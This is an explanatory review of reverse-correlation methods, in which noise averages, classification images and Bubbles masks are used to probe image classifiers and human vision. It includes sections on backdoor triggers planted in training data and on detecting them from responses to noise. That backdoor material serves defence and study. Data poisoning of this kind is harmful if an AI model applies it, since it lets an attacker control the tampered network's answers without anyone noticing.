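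A better test would use inputs for which knowing the correct digit doesn't help predict the network's label, such as fresh noise. The experimenter would set some noise images aside, use the templates to predict the network's labels for them, and compare the accuracy with that of always answering "8", which would match the network's label for most of them. The test digits that the network gets wrong, about 80 in 10,000, would also be useful.

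Borji and Lin ran one experiment that tested how the averages affect the network. They blended the average for a target digit into other images and counted how often the network gave the target as its answer. When the mixture was 80% average and 20% real digit, it did so 21% of the time, where chance is 10%. When noise replaced the real digit, it did so 67% of the time. This difference is consistent with the averages mainly describing the network's behaviour around noise, but a real digit also contains evidence for its own class, which the average has to overcome. When the mean training image of the target was mixed with a real digit in the same proportions, the network gave the target as its answer 99% of the time.

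### Photographs of objects

CIFAR-10 contains 32×32 colour photographs in ten classes, such as birds, cats and ships. Borji and Lin trained a larger convolutional network on it and again averaged a million noise images by class. The averages did not resemble the objects. Borji and Lin suggest this is because the digits, unlike the objects, are centred and aligned. This explanation fits the blurring that occurs when a feature can appear in any position.

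Used as templates, the averages classified 23.7% of the test photographs correctly, only slightly below the result for digits. The mean training images classified only 28.7% correctly. The accuracy gap between the averages and the mean images was therefore much smaller for photographs than for digits, even though only the digit averages were legible.

The experiments on ImageNet, which has a thousand classes, used networks that others had already trained and replaced white noise with structured noise based on CIFAR-10 photographs. ResNet-152, a 152-layer network, gave the best result. Its averages correctly classified 0.18% of 50,000 photographs (90), compared with 0.1% (about 50) by chance. Random guessing would typically land within about 7 of that 50, so the result is probably not luck, but it has no practical value. Two of the seven networks scored below chance.

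ResNet-152 assigned none of the million noise images to 564 of the thousand classes. DenseNet-201 left 998 classes empty, and two other networks put every image into a single class. An empty class has no average, and even an equal split would give each class only a thousand images. Borji and Lin observe that accuracy improves as more classes receive images. This holds for the two ResNets compared with the rest, but MnasNet used 78 classes and was less accurate than the two networks that used only one.

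The noise images were also a poor match for the networks. They were 32×32, to save computing time, but the networks had been trained on 224×224 images. Borji and Lin call the study a pilot and expect better results from full-size noise or from networks trained on small images. They report neither experiment in the paper, so whether full-size white noise would work on ImageNet remains open.

An image without a real object might still trigger the classes that white noise never did, because random noise isn't directed at any class. Other researchers have searched for images that trigger a chosen class. In *SPOOF*, Gupta, Adami and Dolson (2025) build such fooling images from simple pixel operations, targeting each of ImageNet's thousand classes in turn.

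### Noise with some structure

Borji and Lin made the structured noise with a method that Greene and colleagues used in 2014 to study how people recognise scenes. It starts from Gabor patterns, small patches of stripes that fade at the edges. Borji and Lin approximated each of the 60,000 training digits as a weighted sum of 960 Gabor patterns, in three sizes, four orientations and two phases. They then found combinations of weights that tend to vary together and kept the 250 that accounted for the most variance, 96.1% in total. To make a noise image, they chose a random value for each combination, within the range found in real digits, and added up the corresponding patterns. For CIFAR-10 they used 1,520 patterns and 600 combinations for each colour channel.

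The figures below show how often each kind of template classified real images correctly in the experiments by Borji and Lin.

| Images | Chance | Mean training images | White-noise averages | Gabor-noise averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 10% | 63.1% | 25.8% | 35.5% |
| Fashion-MNIST clothing | 10% | – | – | 41.2% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 10% | 28.7% | 23.7% | 21.7% |
| ImageNet photographs, best network | 0.1% | – | – | 0.18% |

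Gabor noise improved the result for digits by about ten percentage points but slightly lowered the result for CIFAR-10. The images also remained very unevenly distributed across classes. In the clothing experiment, the network classified 48% of the million Gabor images as bags, 203 images as sneakers and three as sandals, so the sandal template was an average of only three images.

The experimenter now needs training images to make the noise that improves the results on digits. This noise contains faint traces of digits before the network has classified anything, so some of a better template's accuracy may come from those traces.

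This problem is greater with a third kind of image. Borji and Lin trained two autoencoders, networks that compress an image into a few numbers and rebuild it, for only two passes through the MNIST digits, just enough to produce images with a hint of a digit in them. About 100 of these images, or about ten per digit, were enough to give recognisable averages, compared with 10,000 for white noise. But the average of ten faint 3s will look like a 3 whichever part of the shape the network relied on, so fewer images were needed partly because the autoencoders' images already resembled digits.

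### A planted trigger

Nobody knows in advance which features an ordinary network relies on, so the averages can't be checked against a known answer. Borji and Lin provided a known answer by planting a feature during training. Security researchers call this a backdoor. An attacker adds a small pattern, the trigger, to some of the training images and changes their labels, so the trained network gives the attacker's chosen label whenever the trigger appears.

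They planted three triggers, each in a separate network:

- In the first, they put an x-shaped 3×3 patch in the top left corner of half of the 0s in MNIST and changed the labels of those images to 1.
- In the second, they put a c-shaped patch in the top right corner of half of the 8s and changed their labels to 9.
- In the third, they put an H-shaped patch in the top right corner of half of the birds in CIFAR-10 and changed their labels to cat.

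Borji and Lin left all other training images unchanged. Both digit networks classified clean digits almost perfectly, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have exposed the backdoor. With the patch added, the first network misclassified every 0 in the test set as a 1, and the second failed in the same way on 8s.

They then computed the averages from noise as before. The digit averages still resembled those of the untampered network, but a strong new spot appeared where the patch had been. The tampering was also visible in the CIFAR-10 averages. The noise images were not 0s or 8s, so the digit networks had apparently learned to respond to the patch even without the digit it appeared on in training.

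For comparison, Borji and Lin averaged the gradient of the training loss, a measure of the network's error, over the training images and found it only slightly raised at the patch. By Stein's lemma, the noise average is also an average gradient, but over noisy images. The difference may arise because the network's predictions are almost certain for most training images, so a small change in a few pixels hardly alters its error. Its predictions on noisy images are less certain, so the same pixels have more influence.

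This kind of trigger suits the method unusually well. It always occupies the same few pixels, so every trial contributes evidence about them, and the averages do not blur as they would for a pattern that could appear anywhere. Because the patch's influence is concentrated on so few pixels, the method needs relatively few trials to find it. A network can also learn the trigger as a simple sum in which each bright pixel of the patch adds to the score for the target class. White noise contains parts of the patch by chance, and each part shifts the answer slightly toward that class. On MNIST, the corners are normally blank, so digit strokes do not obscure the patch in the average.

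Many triggers lack these properties. Attackers can blend a faint picture into the whole image, warp the image slightly, or generate a different trigger for each image. White noise would be much less likely to reveal a trigger that warps the image, because no fixed set of pixels goes with it. The test also covered only three tampered networks, and Borji and Lin knew where to look in each. Inspectors using the method would need to know how often the averages of clean networks contain a similar spot by chance, particularly for classes with few noise images.

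### Detecting triggers from the answers to noise

In an independent study, *Noise-Response Analysis of Deep Neural Networks Quantifies Robustness and Fingerprints Structural Malware*, Erichson, Taylor and Mahoney (2020) found another trace of planted triggers in how networks respond to noise. They planted a 3×3 patch in the bottom right corner of training images, and the resulting networks tended to assign noise to the attacker's target class. A clean ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 classified only 0.6% of pure noise images with more than 99% confidence, while the tampered versions did so for 89% to 99.9% of them.

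The difference was smaller in some networks. One tampered PyramidNet was this confident about only 37% of the noise, compared with 0.1% for the clean version. For each network, Erichson and colleagues also picked the noise strength at which the clean and tampered versions differed most, which makes the two look easier to tell apart than they would be for an unknown network. To find the trigger, they calculated gradients at noisy images. The gradients were largest at the pixels of the patch, which agrees with the bright spot in Borji and Lin's averages.

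Untampered networks can also assign most noise images to one class, so this pattern is not in itself evidence of tampering. Borji and Lin's clean network classified most noise as an 8, and DenseNet-201 assigned noise to only two of its thousand classes. Erichson and colleagues therefore relied on the network's confidence. Their approach fits Kang and colleagues' finding that ordinary networks tend to become less certain as inputs become less familiar.

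*Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) presents HTell, a detector that skips the layers that process the image and feeds random numbers directly into the final part of the network, which chooses the class. HTell then checks whether one class receives an unusually large share of the probability. In the main test, it detected 99.03% of 4,850 tampered networks and falsely flagged 2.11% of 426 clean ones, taking about 13 milliseconds per network. The networks included a vision transformer, ViT-B/16, and the backdoor triggers included blended, warped and image-specific ones.

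HTell needs thresholds for each type of network. Yu and colleagues set them using 485 tampered and 85 clean examples. The method identifies the target class but cannot show what the trigger looks like, because it never uses its random numbers as pixels. An inspector could use HTell to find a suspicious network quickly and then look for the trigger with noise averages, but only a fixed patch is likely to show up well.

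### Averages for single units

Borji and Lin also applied the method to individual units inside the networks. They fed in a million random patterns, recorded each unit's activation, and calculated its spike-triggered average, with activation in place of spikes. They did this for two layers of the digit network, whose units receive input from 5×5 and 14×14 pixel areas, and for four layers of the CIFAR-10 network. Each unit in the deepest of those four layers receives input from the whole image.

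Many of the averages showed oriented edges. Borji and Lin report that the first-layer averages exactly matched the weights the network had learned, as the theory predicts for units that each apply a single template to the pixels. This confirms that the procedure works, but anyone with the network could have read those weights directly. The averages from deeper layers are more useful because no single set of weights connects those units to the pixels. However, they are harder to check and are subject to the blanks and distortions that affect nonlinear systems.

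Some units in the CIFAR-10 network gave no usable average because they returned zero for all the noise. These units used ReLU, which returns zero for any negative input. Borji and Lin therefore replaced ReLU in the convolutional layers with tanh, which returns negative values for negative inputs. The published CIFAR-10 filters describe this modified network.

They also added the average activity that "car" noise had produced in the sixth convolutional layer to the activity produced by a picture of a frog, and the network changed its answer to car. This worked easily for some classes, such as cat and bird, but less well for others, such as horse. In a related experiment on digits, they raised the constants in different layers. Raising them in the fully connected layer near the output made the network more likely to recognise any target digit in noise. Raising them in the second convolutional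 layer helped with 3 but made 0 and 1 harder to recognise.

### Newer vision models

Nobody appears to have published a repeat of these class averages on a current vision model in 2025 or 2026. The closest recent work is *Modern Self-Supervised Vision Transformers Are Pareidolic* (Lin, Qin and colleagues, 2026), which fed white noise to DINO, DINOv2 and DINOv3. These models divide an image into patches and learn from unlabelled pictures to describe each patch. They do not assign classes, so the noise images cannot be sorted by class and averaged.

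Lin and colleagues looked at the descriptions of the patches instead. White noise has no spatial structure, but the descriptions formed smooth waves or grid-like patterns across the image. To measure how much of this came from the model, they compared the responses to eight different noise images. In the last layer, 22% of the response stayed the same across images for DINO, 76% for DINOv2 and 95% for DINOv3. They trace the difference to a training task that has the newer models predict the content of hidden patches.

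The fixed pattern also affects how the models handle real photographs, making patches look alike because of their position in the pattern, even when they belong to different objects. When Lin and colleagues reduced the pattern in the base-sized DINOv3, a standard method located an object in 68.1% of photographs from one common dataset, up from 42.5%.

If most of a model's response is the same for every noise image, a classifier built on it may give nearly all the images the same label, as DenseNet-201 did. Graded scores would again avoid the problem, because the constant part of a score doesn't affect its covariance with the noise.

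## Noise added to a face, for people and for two networks

Borji and Lin's averages mainly describe how networks behave around pure noise, which is unlike anything the networks were trained on. Adding the noise to a base image keeps the input closer to a real picture. In *Implementation-Independent Representation for Deep Convolutional Neural Networks and Humans in Processing Faces*, Song, Qu and colleagues (2021) used a face as the base image and had both people and networks classify the noisy faces as male or female.

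Song and colleagues' main network was VGG-Face, a 16-layer network from 2015 that had been trained on more than two million photographs to recognise 2,622 people. They replaced its last layer with one with two outputs, male and female, and trained only that layer, using 21,458 photographs of 52 people. The modified network correctly classified 98.6% of 1,000 photographs of other people.

The base image was the 250th of 500 blends between the average male and average female training faces. VGG-Face assigned it a 54% probability of being female. VGG-Face then classified this face under 20,000 noise patterns, and 16 students classified it under 1,000 patterns each. VGG-Face classified it as male in 58.7% of trials, and the students did so in 49.8%. Subtracting the average noise on "male" trials from the average on "female" trials gave one classification image for VGG-Face and one for the students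 as a group.

A base image on the border between two answers makes the experiment efficient, because a small change in either direction can switch the answer. But the classification image then describes only what makes this particular face look more male or more female. Song and colleagues added the classification image to the base face to make a female "prototype" and subtracted it to make a male one. The prototypes do look like a woman and a man, but much of that realism comes from the base face, which already has eyes and a mouth. Before making them, Song and colleagues rescaled each classification image to the same maximum, so a faint one looks as strong as a clear one. Dotsch (2026) warns in *Reverse-Correlation Image-Classification Toolbox*, the manual for the software that generated the noise, that images with different scaling cannot be compared by eye.

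### Noise made of stripes

Song and colleagues built their noise from sinusoids, which are stripes whose brightness rises and falls smoothly. At the coarsest scale, one patch covers the whole picture, with two light-dark cycles across it. Each finer scale halves the patches' width and quadruples their number, up to 256 patches and 32 cycles across the picture. Each patch combines 12 sets of stripes, one for each combination of six orientations and two positions, and a random number between −1 and 1 sets the contrast of each set. The 341 patches together need 4,092 random numbers, while independent noise on every pixel of the 512×512 image would need 262,144.

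This cuts the requirement from 6.6 million trials to about 100,000, using the earlier estimate of 25 trials per number for an observer who weights everything equally. Coarse features need far fewer trials. A component at the coarsest scale changes 256 times as many pixels as one at the finest, with the same range of contrast, so it has much more influence on the match with a broad template.

Suppose an observer's template has the same total squared weight at each of the five scales. The two coarsest scales of noise would then produce 94% of the variation in the match. This observer would need about 400 trials to bring a typical component at the coarsest scale to a signal-to-noise ratio of 4, about 6,400 at the next scale and 100,000 at the third. The finest scale would require 26 million trials.

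This helps explain why experiments with a base image and coarse noise can work with several hundred trials. *Reverse-correlating mental representations of sex-typed bodies* compared images of bodies made from different numbers of trials. Raters could already tell the intended sex from images made with 100 trials. The odds ratio between the intended sex and the sex they saw rose from 3.5 with 100 trials to 7.0 with 300, but only to 8.5 with 700.

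The conference abstract *Novel Tailored Noise Accelerates Reverse Correlation Experiments* (Duwell and Greenberg, 2026) compared white noise with noise that had the same mixture of coarse and fine detail as the base image. Participants judged which way two rectangles were tilted. The tailored noise produced readable classification images from fewer than 1,000 trials, while white noise did not even with 3,750.

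Song and colleagues conclude that VGG-Face and people both rely mainly on coarse patterns to judge gender, but their experiment adds little evidence for this. After correcting for the number of tests, they found that 104 of the 4,092 components had a significant effect on VGG-Face and 12 had a significant effect on people. The two coarsest scales, which together have 60 components, accounted for 40 of the 104 and nine of the 12. However, coarse noise like theirs would make coarse components stand out even for an observer who gave every scale equal weight. The conclusion may well be right, since photographs also have most of their contrast in coarse patterns and Song and colleagues cite earlier studies that reached the same conclusion about people.

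### How closely the images agree

The classification images of VGG-Face and the students had a correlation of 0.73 across all pixels. Song and colleagues then repeated the experiment with AlexNet, an eight-layer network from 2012 trained to sort 1.2 million photographs into a thousand kinds of object. With a new last layer for gender, AlexNet classified 89.3% of the test faces correctly. Its classification image was almost uncorrelated with the students' (r = −0.04).

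The table gives the correlations at each scale. The last column is a calculated benchmark, the expected correlation between two observers with identical templates and no internal noise after 16,000 and 20,000 trials, if the template has equal total squared weight at every scale.

| Cycles per image | Components | VGG-Face and people | AlexNet and people | Identical observers (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
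| 2 | 12 | 0.87 | −0.28 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 48 | 0.76 | 0.03 | 0.98 |
| 8 | 192 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.74 |
| 16 | 768 | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| 32 | 3,072 | 0.11 | 0.03 | 0.01 |

At the two finest scales, averaging leaves mostly noise, so even identical observers would produce almost unrelated images. The low correlations at those scales are therefore not evidence that VGG-Face and people use fine detail differently. At 8 cycles, the measured correlation of 0.25 is well below the benchmark, which suggests a real difference, although internal noise and disagreement among the students would also lower it. Comparing the classification images from two random halves of the students' trials would show how much agreement is possible.

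AlexNet's correlation of −0.28 doesn't show that it has the opposite template, because with only 12 components, two unrelated images would typically have a correlation of about 0.3, positive or negative. At 8 cycles, chance correlations are typically about 0.07, so AlexNet's 0.25 is probably real, and it equals VGG-Face's. Song and colleagues describe AlexNet's information as completely different from people's, which is too strong for the 8-cycle scale.

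They also aligned 26,902 real faces with the base face and scored them using the classification images as templates. They measured the gap between women's and men's scores with Cohen's d, the difference between the two averages divided by the typical spread within each group. The image from VGG-Face gave d = 1.62 and the one from people 1.58. A scrambled image gave 0.30. If the scores follow bell curves, a d of 1.62 means the best cut-off would classify about 79% of the faces correctly. The template therefore captures a real difference between male and female faces, but VGG-Face evidently uses much more than this.

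With AlexNet's classification image, d was −0.35, so men scored slightly higher on a template where women should score higher. AlexNet classifies almost nine in ten real faces correctly, so the image does not capture the features it uses to do so.

### Identity training or a failure in noise

Song and colleagues argue that VGG-Face resembles people because both had learned to tell individuals apart before judging gender, whereas AlexNet had learned only to classify objects. To check whether AlexNet's simpler design caused the difference, they tested VGG-16, which has the same architecture as VGG-Face but learned to classify objects. Its classification image also differed greatly from people's. The main findings held when they retrained the last layers with equal numbers of men and women, and with photographs from another collection.

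These checks leave two differences between the networks, in their training task and their training images. VGG-Face was trained to identify people, using only pictures of faces. In the training images for AlexNet and VGG-16, faces appeared only as part of pictures of other things. A fair test of identity training would train two networks on the same face photographs, one to name the person and the other to do something else, such as estimate age.

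Another possibility is that the noise disrupts AlexNet so badly that its answers no longer reflect how it normally judges faces. AlexNet was so biased towards "male" on the noisy faces that Song and colleagues changed the rule for its answers. Kang and colleagues found that unfamiliar inputs push a network towards the best single answer to give for every input, which here would be "male" because 68% of the photographs used to train the new last layer were of men. If the bias disappears after training on equal numbers of men and women, that would support this explanation.

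A further complication is that the new rule counted AlexNet's answer as "male" whenever the male output was above its average across all the noisy faces. Song and colleagues found that the old and new rules gave nearly identical images for VGG-Face (r = 0.99), but this may not hold for AlexNet. If some noise patterns raise both the male and female outputs, the male output partly measures this general rise. Subtracting the female output would remove it.

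Jang, McCormack and Tong (2021), in *Noise-trained deep neural networks effectively predict human vision and its neural responses*, tested 20 people and eight object classifiers from that period, including AlexNet and VGG-16, on 800 photographs from 16 categories. They varied the signal share, which is 1 for a clean picture and 0 for pure noise, and found the share at which each person or network got half the answers right. A lower share means better tolerance of noise.

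| Noise | People | Networks |
|---|---|---|
| White | 0.255 | 0.535 |
| Correlated across neighbouring pixels | 0.315 | 0.446 |

The networks needed a much clearer picture than people did. White noise impaired the networks more than correlated noise, while correlated noise was harder for people. As the noise increased, the networks tended to give the same few answers, such as "hare" and "cat". The sinusoid noise on Song and colleagues' faces is closer to correlated noise, because its contrast stays the same each time the stripes get twice as fine, roughly as in photographs. Standard networks perform better with correlated noise than with white noise, but still worse than people.

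Jang and colleagues also asked participants to mark the parts of each picture they had used, and compared these with the parts that mattered to VGG-19, an object classifier. To find the parts that mattered to VGG-19, they traced its output back through its layers to the pixels. When the signal share was 0.8 or more, the two sets of parts matched well. In heavier noise they matched reliably only for a version of VGG-19 that had also been trained on noisy pictures. An object classifier can therefore use much the same parts of a clear picture as people do and still appear quite unlike them in an experiment that relies on noise.

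The main objection to this explanation is that VGG-Face produced a human-like image, though Song and colleagues don't mention training it on noise. Its training on faces may have made it more tolerant of noise on faces, but Jang and colleagues tested only object classifiers, so their study can't settle this. If it did, Song and colleagues found a difference in robustness, and AlexNet might still judge clear faces much as people do.

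More recent evidence also counts against the idea that a network needs identity training. *Perceived face similarity reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives* (2026) compared six networks with the same architecture, each trained on a different task. It tested their predictions against 864 people's judgments of how different two faces looked, including pairs chosen so that the networks' predictions differed. The networks trained to classify objects, identify faces or recover the 3D scene behind a picture matched people's judgments most robustly. This shows that object training can lead to human-like judgments of faces, but it does not overturn the gender result, because judging similarity is a different task from judging gender.

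The most direct way to separate the two explanations would be to add the same noise to real faces of known gender and measure AlexNet's accuracy. If accuracy stayed near 89%, the noise would not be the cause. If accuracy fell close to 50%, the classification image would describe a network that could no longer do the task.

An experimenter could also repeat the study with weaker noise, starting from the blend that AlexNet scores as neutral and recording the difference between its two outputs. Because AlexNet always gives the same scores for the same image, it can respond consistently to changes too faint for a person to notice. If its classification image became more human-like as the noise weakened, that would suggest the noise caused the difference between AlexNet and people. If the image stayed different from the human one at every moderate noise strength, that would support Song and colleagues.

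Another useful test would be to train an object classifier on noisy pictures, as Jang and colleagues did. A human-like classification image from such a network would show that identity training is unnecessary, though it would leave open what the original AlexNet relied on. Later experiments avoid pixel noise by varying the shape and texture of generated faces.

### Telling a classification image from chance

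Subtracting one average from another always produces a picture, even if every answer was random. Brinkman, Goffin and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying the informational value of classification images*, proposed a test based on the image's length (the square root of the sum of its squared pixel values). Random answers leave only noise, which has a typical length, while consistent answers add a template to that noise and make the image longer.

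To find the typical length, Brinkman and colleagues simulate 10,000 participants who answer the same trials at random. The informational value is then

(observed length − median simulated length) / (1.4826 × MAD),

where MAD is the median distance of the simulated lengths from their own median. The factor 1.4826 makes the denominator comparable to a standard deviation. They treat a value above 1.96 as evidence of a signal.

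In a laboratory, 62 people completed 1,000 trials each, and another 89 did the same online. On each trial, they saw two noisy versions of a face and chose the one that looked more male or more female. The classification images of 68% of the laboratory group and 54% of the online group passed the test. When some participants repeated the task a few days later, those with higher values on the test tended to produce images more similar to their first ones.

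These percentages are probably too high. Schmitz, Rougier and Yzerbyt (2019), in *Comment on "Quantifying the informational value of classification images"*, found that the original code had left out the factor 1.4826, which inflated the values by almost half. With the correct formula, only 0.6% of simulated random responders passed a threshold meant to let through 5%. The test's chance of detecting someone who answered randomly on three quarters of the trials also fell, from 55% to 30%. Counting the simulated images that are longer than the observed one would give the intended error rate without assuming a bell curve.

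For a network, shuffled answers are again a suitable comparison, because they keep any bias towards "male". Passing this test would rule out chance but not disruption by noise, since AlexNet might respond to the noise very consistently and still judge clear faces differently. The informational value also doesn't show where in the image the signal is. Pixel and cluster tests do, but the experimenter first has to choose how much to smooth the image.

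Asking people to rate the classification images can also produce false positives. Social psychologists often make one image per group of participants, for example one from prejudiced people and one from unprejudiced people, and ask new volunteers which looks more trustworthy. Even if the groups do not differ, their images will differ slightly by chance, and a hundred raters may well agree that one looks more trustworthy. A test that treats only the raters as its sample will then show a significant difference, and adding raters makes this error more likely. *The Neglected C of Intercultural Relations* explains that the usual analysis ignores the chance variation in the images.

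Cone et al. (2020) drew attention to this problem in *Type I Error Is Inflated in the Two-Phase Reverse Correlation Procedure*. According to Schmitz, Rougier and Yzerbyt (2024), in *Introducing the brief reverse correlation*, Cone et al. estimated that it might affect about 66% of past research. The remedy is to have raters judge a separate image from every participant. *De-gendering and dehumanization in mental representations*, a study of how people picture autistic men and women, did this with 527 images. Individual images are noisier than group averages, so Schmitz and colleagues tried showing 12 or 20 noisy faces on each trial instead of two. Independent judges found the resulting images at least as good as those from the usual design.

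A face-recognition network can also take the place of the raters. *Reverse correlation images and real faces* (Ueda, 2025), a conference abstract, describes an experiment in which participants memorised a face and then repeatedly chose which of two noisy faces looked more like it. A recognition network measured how closely each classification image resembled the memorised face. The similarity settled after about 200 trials, and the images contained features of the right face, but the network could not always identify which face a group had memorised. A person's rating can depend on which other images they have just seen, while a network's score does not. But blurred, noisy faces may be unlike the images the network was trained on, so its failures do not necessarily mean that the participants had forgotten the face.

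Song and colleagues avoided raters by comparing pixels directly, but their conclusion about training has a similar weakness because it rests on one network trained on identity and two trained on objects. Running 20,000 trials makes each classification image more precise but does not show how much the images would vary between networks with the same kind of training. To measure that, an experimenter would have to train several networks of each kind from different random starting weights and treat each network, rather than each trial, as one member of the sample.

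## Hiding random parts of an image or a sound

Noise alters every part of a picture, which may be why AlexNet's classification image looked so unlike people's. The Bubbles method instead hides most of the picture and leaves the rest visible through random holes. Gosselin and Schyns (2001) introduced it in *Bubbles* to find out which visual information people use when they categorise the same faces, objects and scenes in different ways.

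In *Understanding Visual Categorization from the Use of Information*, Bonnar, Schyns and Gosselin (2001) used the method with 45 students and 20 pictures of faces, which showed ten people with a neutral and a happy expression each. One group of 15 students named the person, another judged whether the face was male or female, and the third judged whether it was expressive.

For each trial, a computer split a face into six levels of detail, from coarse to fine. It always showed the coarsest level and covered each of the others with a grey mask pierced by holes. The finer levels had smaller holes but more of them, so each level revealed the same area on average. The computer added the levels together to make the picture the student saw, and adjusted the number of holes so that students answered about 75% of trials correctly. They needed an average of 33 holes to name the person, 20 to judge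 gender and 15 to judge expression.

To make the map, write W_t(p) for how open the mask was at point p on trial t, from 0 (hidden) to 1 (fully visible). Let c_t be 1 if the answer was correct and 0 if it was wrong. The value of the map at p is

B(p) = Σ_t c_t W_t(p) / Σ_t W_t(p).

A point's value is the share of correct answers among trials on which the point was visible, with each trial weighted by how visible it was. A point that makes no difference gets the overall share, 0.75. Suppose the left eye is visible on 30% of trials, and people are right on 85% of those and 71% of the rest. The eye then gets a value of 0.85 and stands out from its surroundings.

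Bonnar and colleagues calculated a separate map for each level of detail. At the finest level, the students used the eyes, mouth and chin to name the person, the eye on the left of the picture to judge gender, and the mouth to judge expression. All three groups saw the same faces, so these differences came from the task. The maps only partly matched those of a computer program that compared the visible pixels with stored pictures, so people were not simply using whatever differed most between the pictures. Gibson, Wasserman and colleagues (2005) later used Bubbles with pigeons and found that the birds relied on some of the same features as people.

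The method also works with sound. An experimenter can plot a sound by time and frequency, then let the listener hear it clearly only in a few random patches of the plot. Osses and colleagues count this "auditory bubbles" approach as a form of reverse correlation, although their own toolbox focuses on added noise.

### What a Bubbles map leaves out

Murray and Gold (2004), in *Troubles with bubbles*, worked out what the map estimates when a linear observer has to tell picture X from picture Y. Here I_X(p) and I_Y(p) are how much each picture differs from the grey background at point p, and T(p) is the observer's template. Revealing the point adds T(p)I_X(p) to the observer's sum when the picture is X, and T(p)I_Y(p) when it is Y. This helps if the added amount is positive for X or negative for Y, so the benefit over both kinds of trial is proportional to T(p)(I_X(p) − I_Y(p)).

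The holes also blur the map. Each hole reveals the points around its centre as well, and the analysis then adds up the holes themselves. With b for the shape of a hole, ∗ for blurring and ⊙ for point-by-point multiplication, the expected map is

E[B] = u + v · b ∗ b ∗ (T ⊙ (I_X − I_Y)),

where u and v are constants. The derivation assumes that the observer gives both answers equally often and that the sum varies equally for the two pictures. For round Gaussian holes, the two blurs together are about 1.4 times as wide as a single hole.

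Suppose that the observer's template at four points is (1, 1, −1, 1) and the difference between the two pictures at those points is (1, 0, −1, −1). Without the blur, the map is proportional to (1, 0, 1, −1). The observer uses the second point as much as the others, but the map is zero there because the two pictures are identical at that point. The fourth value is negative because the observer treats evidence for one picture at that point as evidence for the other. A classification image from added noise would recover all four weights.

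Murray and Gold therefore consider Bubbles unnecessary for linear observers. Researchers can calculate the Bubbles map from the classification image, but not the other way round. Murray and Gold also suggest that Bubbles may seem to need fewer trials only because its maps are so blurred, and that adding smooth noise instead might take just as few trials.

According to *Reply to Gosselin and Schyns* (Murray and Gold, 2004), Gosselin and Schyns argued in response, in *No troubles with bubbles*, that the linear observer was too simple a model to set standards for research on categorisation. They also argued that holes one pixel wide would remove the blur, and that dividing the map by I_X − I_Y would then recover the template. Division fails where the pictures are identical and magnifies errors where they are nearly identical. If the difference at a point is a hundredth of its usual size, the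 error there becomes a hundred times as large.

People do use such points, including the line that never moved in Ahumada's experiment. If they perform better when a hole reveals that line, the line will appear in a Bubbles map, even though the formula gives it a value of zero. The formula is therefore unreliable for observers who compare one part of a picture with another.

### Whether the holes change what people do

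A more practical objection is that people who see only fragments may use whichever fragments they get. Murray and Gold tested this with four discs, each with a wedge cut out. When the wedges face inwards, people see a square whose edges seem to continue across the empty gaps between the discs. Rotating the discs slightly makes the square look fat or thin. In another version, all the wedges face the same way and no square appears. Earlier experiments with added noise had shown that people judged the square by one or two whole vertical sides, including the gaps. When no square appeared, they used only one disc.

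Three students then did the same tasks with the pictures visible only through about 30 small holes. In the version without a square, each student used two or three discs. With the square, one student used only one disc. Their maps could not show the gaps, because a hole over an empty grey area reveals nothing.

Only three people did the Bubbles task, and none of them also did the task with added noise. But all eight people in the noise experiments had used a single disc when there was no square. If the method made no difference, the chance that the three people who used several discs would all be in the Bubbles group is one in 165. The stimuli differed slightly, which Murray and Gold consider unimportant because the earlier result had held up with very similar discs.

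In their reply, Gosselin and Schyns reported that people used roughly similar strategies with holes and with noise when identifying faces. They also pointed out that people often see objects partly hidden by others. Murray and Gold answered that the classification image in the face experiment had been calculated incorrectly, and that people rarely look at a face through 25 small openings. Gosselin and Schyns's reply also included a face experiment with 400 to 700 tiny holes, which leave something visible in every region, so people have less reason to change what they look at. Murray and Gold said that the reply left out the experiment with the discs. Even if the results for faces are right, they don't show that holes are harmless in other tasks, so an experimenter has to check each new task.

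Murray and Gold's own suggestion was to multiply the contrast at every point by a random number with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of about 0.1. The whole picture then stays visible. For a network, Stein's lemma shows what this gives. If x is the picture, measured relative to grey, and n is white Gaussian noise, then

cov(n, f(x ⊙ (1 + n))) = σ² x ⊙ E[∇f],

so each pixel gets its average gradient multiplied by its own value. As with Bubbles, a pixel that matches the grey background gets zero however much the network depends on it.

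Hiding parts of a picture can change which parts decide a trained network's answer, even though the network uses the same strategy on every trial. Suppose a network judges gender correctly whenever it finds at least one eye and otherwise guesses. If each eye is independently visible on 30% of trials, the network is always right when the left eye is visible and right 65% of the time when it is not. The same figures hold for the right eye, so the map highlights both. But in the complete picture, hiding only one eye would change nothing, because the other would still be visible. The map correctly shows that each eye is enough on its own, but a reader could easily conclude that the network needs both.

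### Digits, speech and sleep

Thoret, Andrillon, Léger and Pressnitzer (2021) adapted both the added-noise method and Bubbles to trained classifiers. They fed the classifiers noisy versions of the training examples or, when those were unavailable, artificial noisy samples. They distinguished discriminative information, the part of the input that has the most weight in the classifier's decision, from represented information, the features most typical of each class as the classifier represents it.

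In a classifier that separates handwritten 3s from 8s, for example, the discriminative information lies on the left, where the loops of an 8 close and those of a 3 stay open. The represented information for 3 could include the whole digit, even though most of its strokes also occur in an 8. Borji and Lin's class averages are an attempt to find the represented information. In the earlier dispute, Gosselin and Schyns had used "represented" for what a classification image recovers and "potent" for what a Bubbles map recovers.

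MNIST digits also show a weakness of masks. The digits are white on black, so if hidden areas are black too, hiding the open side of a 3 doesn't change the image. A map made only from 3s therefore cannot show that the network relies on the absence of a stroke there. Adding 8s helps because they have strokes in that area. Adding noise also helps because it can create a faint stroke there.

Thoret and colleagues tested three different types of classifier:

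- A convolutional network recognised handwritten digits. In quantitative comparisons, their method matched leading ways of explaining such networks at the time.
- A support vector machine, which looks for the boundary that leaves the widest margin between two classes, separated speech from music.
- A random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees, identified stages of sleep from recordings of electrical activity in the body.

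They found the resulting features easy to interpret in all three cases. But the comparison between Borji and Lin's network and logistic regression showed that an easily readable map may still describe a classifier badly. The quantitative comparison is therefore better evidence, though it covers only the convolutional network. The random forest perhaps best shows why the method is useful. Each tree applies a series of tests, such as whether a measurement is above a certain value, so its output changes only in jumps. A gradient map would be blank, as it would for a yes-or-no answer, but reverse correlation still works.

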